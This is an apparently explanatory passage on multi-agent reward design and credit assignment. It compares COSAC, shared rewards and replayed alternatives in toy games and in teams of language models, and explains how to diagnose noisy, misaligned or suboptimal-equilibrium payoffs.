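| Shared reward | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.102 |
| Replaying and rescoring alternatives | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.273 |

COSAC's advantage grows with team size, as expected from the argument about noise, but the shared reward does slightly better with two agents. Replaying alternatives does worst. It assigned credit far more accurately than the shared reward did in a separate test with 16 agents, but its replays take up scored runs that the other methods use for further training.

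The fitted model can also fail. In one game, two agents receive 1 if their numbers are both even or both odd, and −1 otherwise. The second agent sees the first agent's number and should choose an even number if it is even and an odd number if it is odd. A model with one term per agent gives the second agent the same credit for an even number whatever the first has chosen. Regret was 0.144 with this model, compared with 0.104 with the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced regret to 0.084, but the number of these terms can grow very quickly as teams get larger.

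Deshmukh and colleagues then trained teams of four small language models, which took turns answering ten science questions, each reading the earlier answers. When the reward required the models to agree on the right answer, training with COSAC lost 17% less reward than training with the shared reward, and reached a final reward of 0.91 rather than 0.84. When the reward was for individual correctness, the shared reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. The models initially disagreed on all ten questions and had room to improve, so the results are about learning speed on questions like these.

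In the coding test, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten programming tasks, and unit tests scored the final program. COSAC reduced the reward lost during training by 61%, but this figure needs several qualifications:

- One task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without it, the reduction was 24%.
- COSAC won on four tasks, tied on two and lost on four.
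- Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 runs.
- COSAC used four times its default learning rate, to make up for its smaller credit values.

COSAC needs no extra unit tests, but it samples four continuations for each agent in each run, or 16 in total for this team. This tradeoff is worthwhile if scoring takes a lot of time or compute and generating text takes little. To fit the reward model, COSAC also has to sort each agent's texts into a few groups, and it predicts the same reward for all texts in a group, even if one contains a serious bug.

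### Finding out why a team performs badly

If a team's results are poor, the agents may be failing to learn from a noisy payoff, learning from a misaligned one, or stuck at a suboptimal equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer's "intelligence" measure helps to separate these causes. It is the share of an agent's possible actions that would have given it no higher payoff than the action it took, with everyone else's actions fixed, so a best response scores 1.

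An assessor can calculate this score twice, once with the agent's own payoff and once with W. The two running games have an example of each problem:

| Joint action and payoff | Score by own payoff | Score by W | Team value | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 at (B, B), team payoff | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 out of 14 | The agents have not learned to raise their payoffs |
| Game 1 at (A, A), equal sharing | 1 | 1/2 | 10 out of 14 | The payoff is misaligned |
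| Game 2 at (A, C), difference payoff | 1 | 1 | 11 out of 19 | The equilibrium is suboptimal |

The score needs the same alternative runs as the deviation test. It should use the signal that trains the agents, after any normalisation and with any estimated counterfactual. Checking the formula alone would have missed the problem with COSAC's fitted model in the game of odd and even numbers. If agents act in sequence, later agents should be able to react in the alternative runs.

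Random events increase the number of runs needed. If two actions' results differ by δ on average and each result has standard deviation s, each action needs about 8s²/δ² runs for the difference to be twice its standard error. Using the same random events for both actions can reduce this number, but the reduction was not enough in the wildfire study.

Noise can make an agent score low by its own payoff, but so can too little training. The assessor can check for noise by averaging the payoff over more rounds before each update, while keeping the number of updates the same. If the team then does better, noise was at least part of the problem, and a better baseline may help. Averaging doesn't correct a misaligned payoff, and may only lead the agents to the wrong joint action more reliably.

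Another test is to start the agents at the best known joint action. If they stay there but do badly from other starting points, the problem is a suboptimal equilibrium, and a less noisy payoff with the same equilibria won't remove it. If they leave in the same direction in every run, the payoff is probably misaligned. If they drift away in different directions, the cause is more likely to be noise or too much exploration.

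Wolpert and Lawson's simulations showed that a payoff can fail the alignment test and still be the best one available. Before replacing such a payoff, the designer should train a second team with an aligned payoff and compare the team values that the two teams reach.
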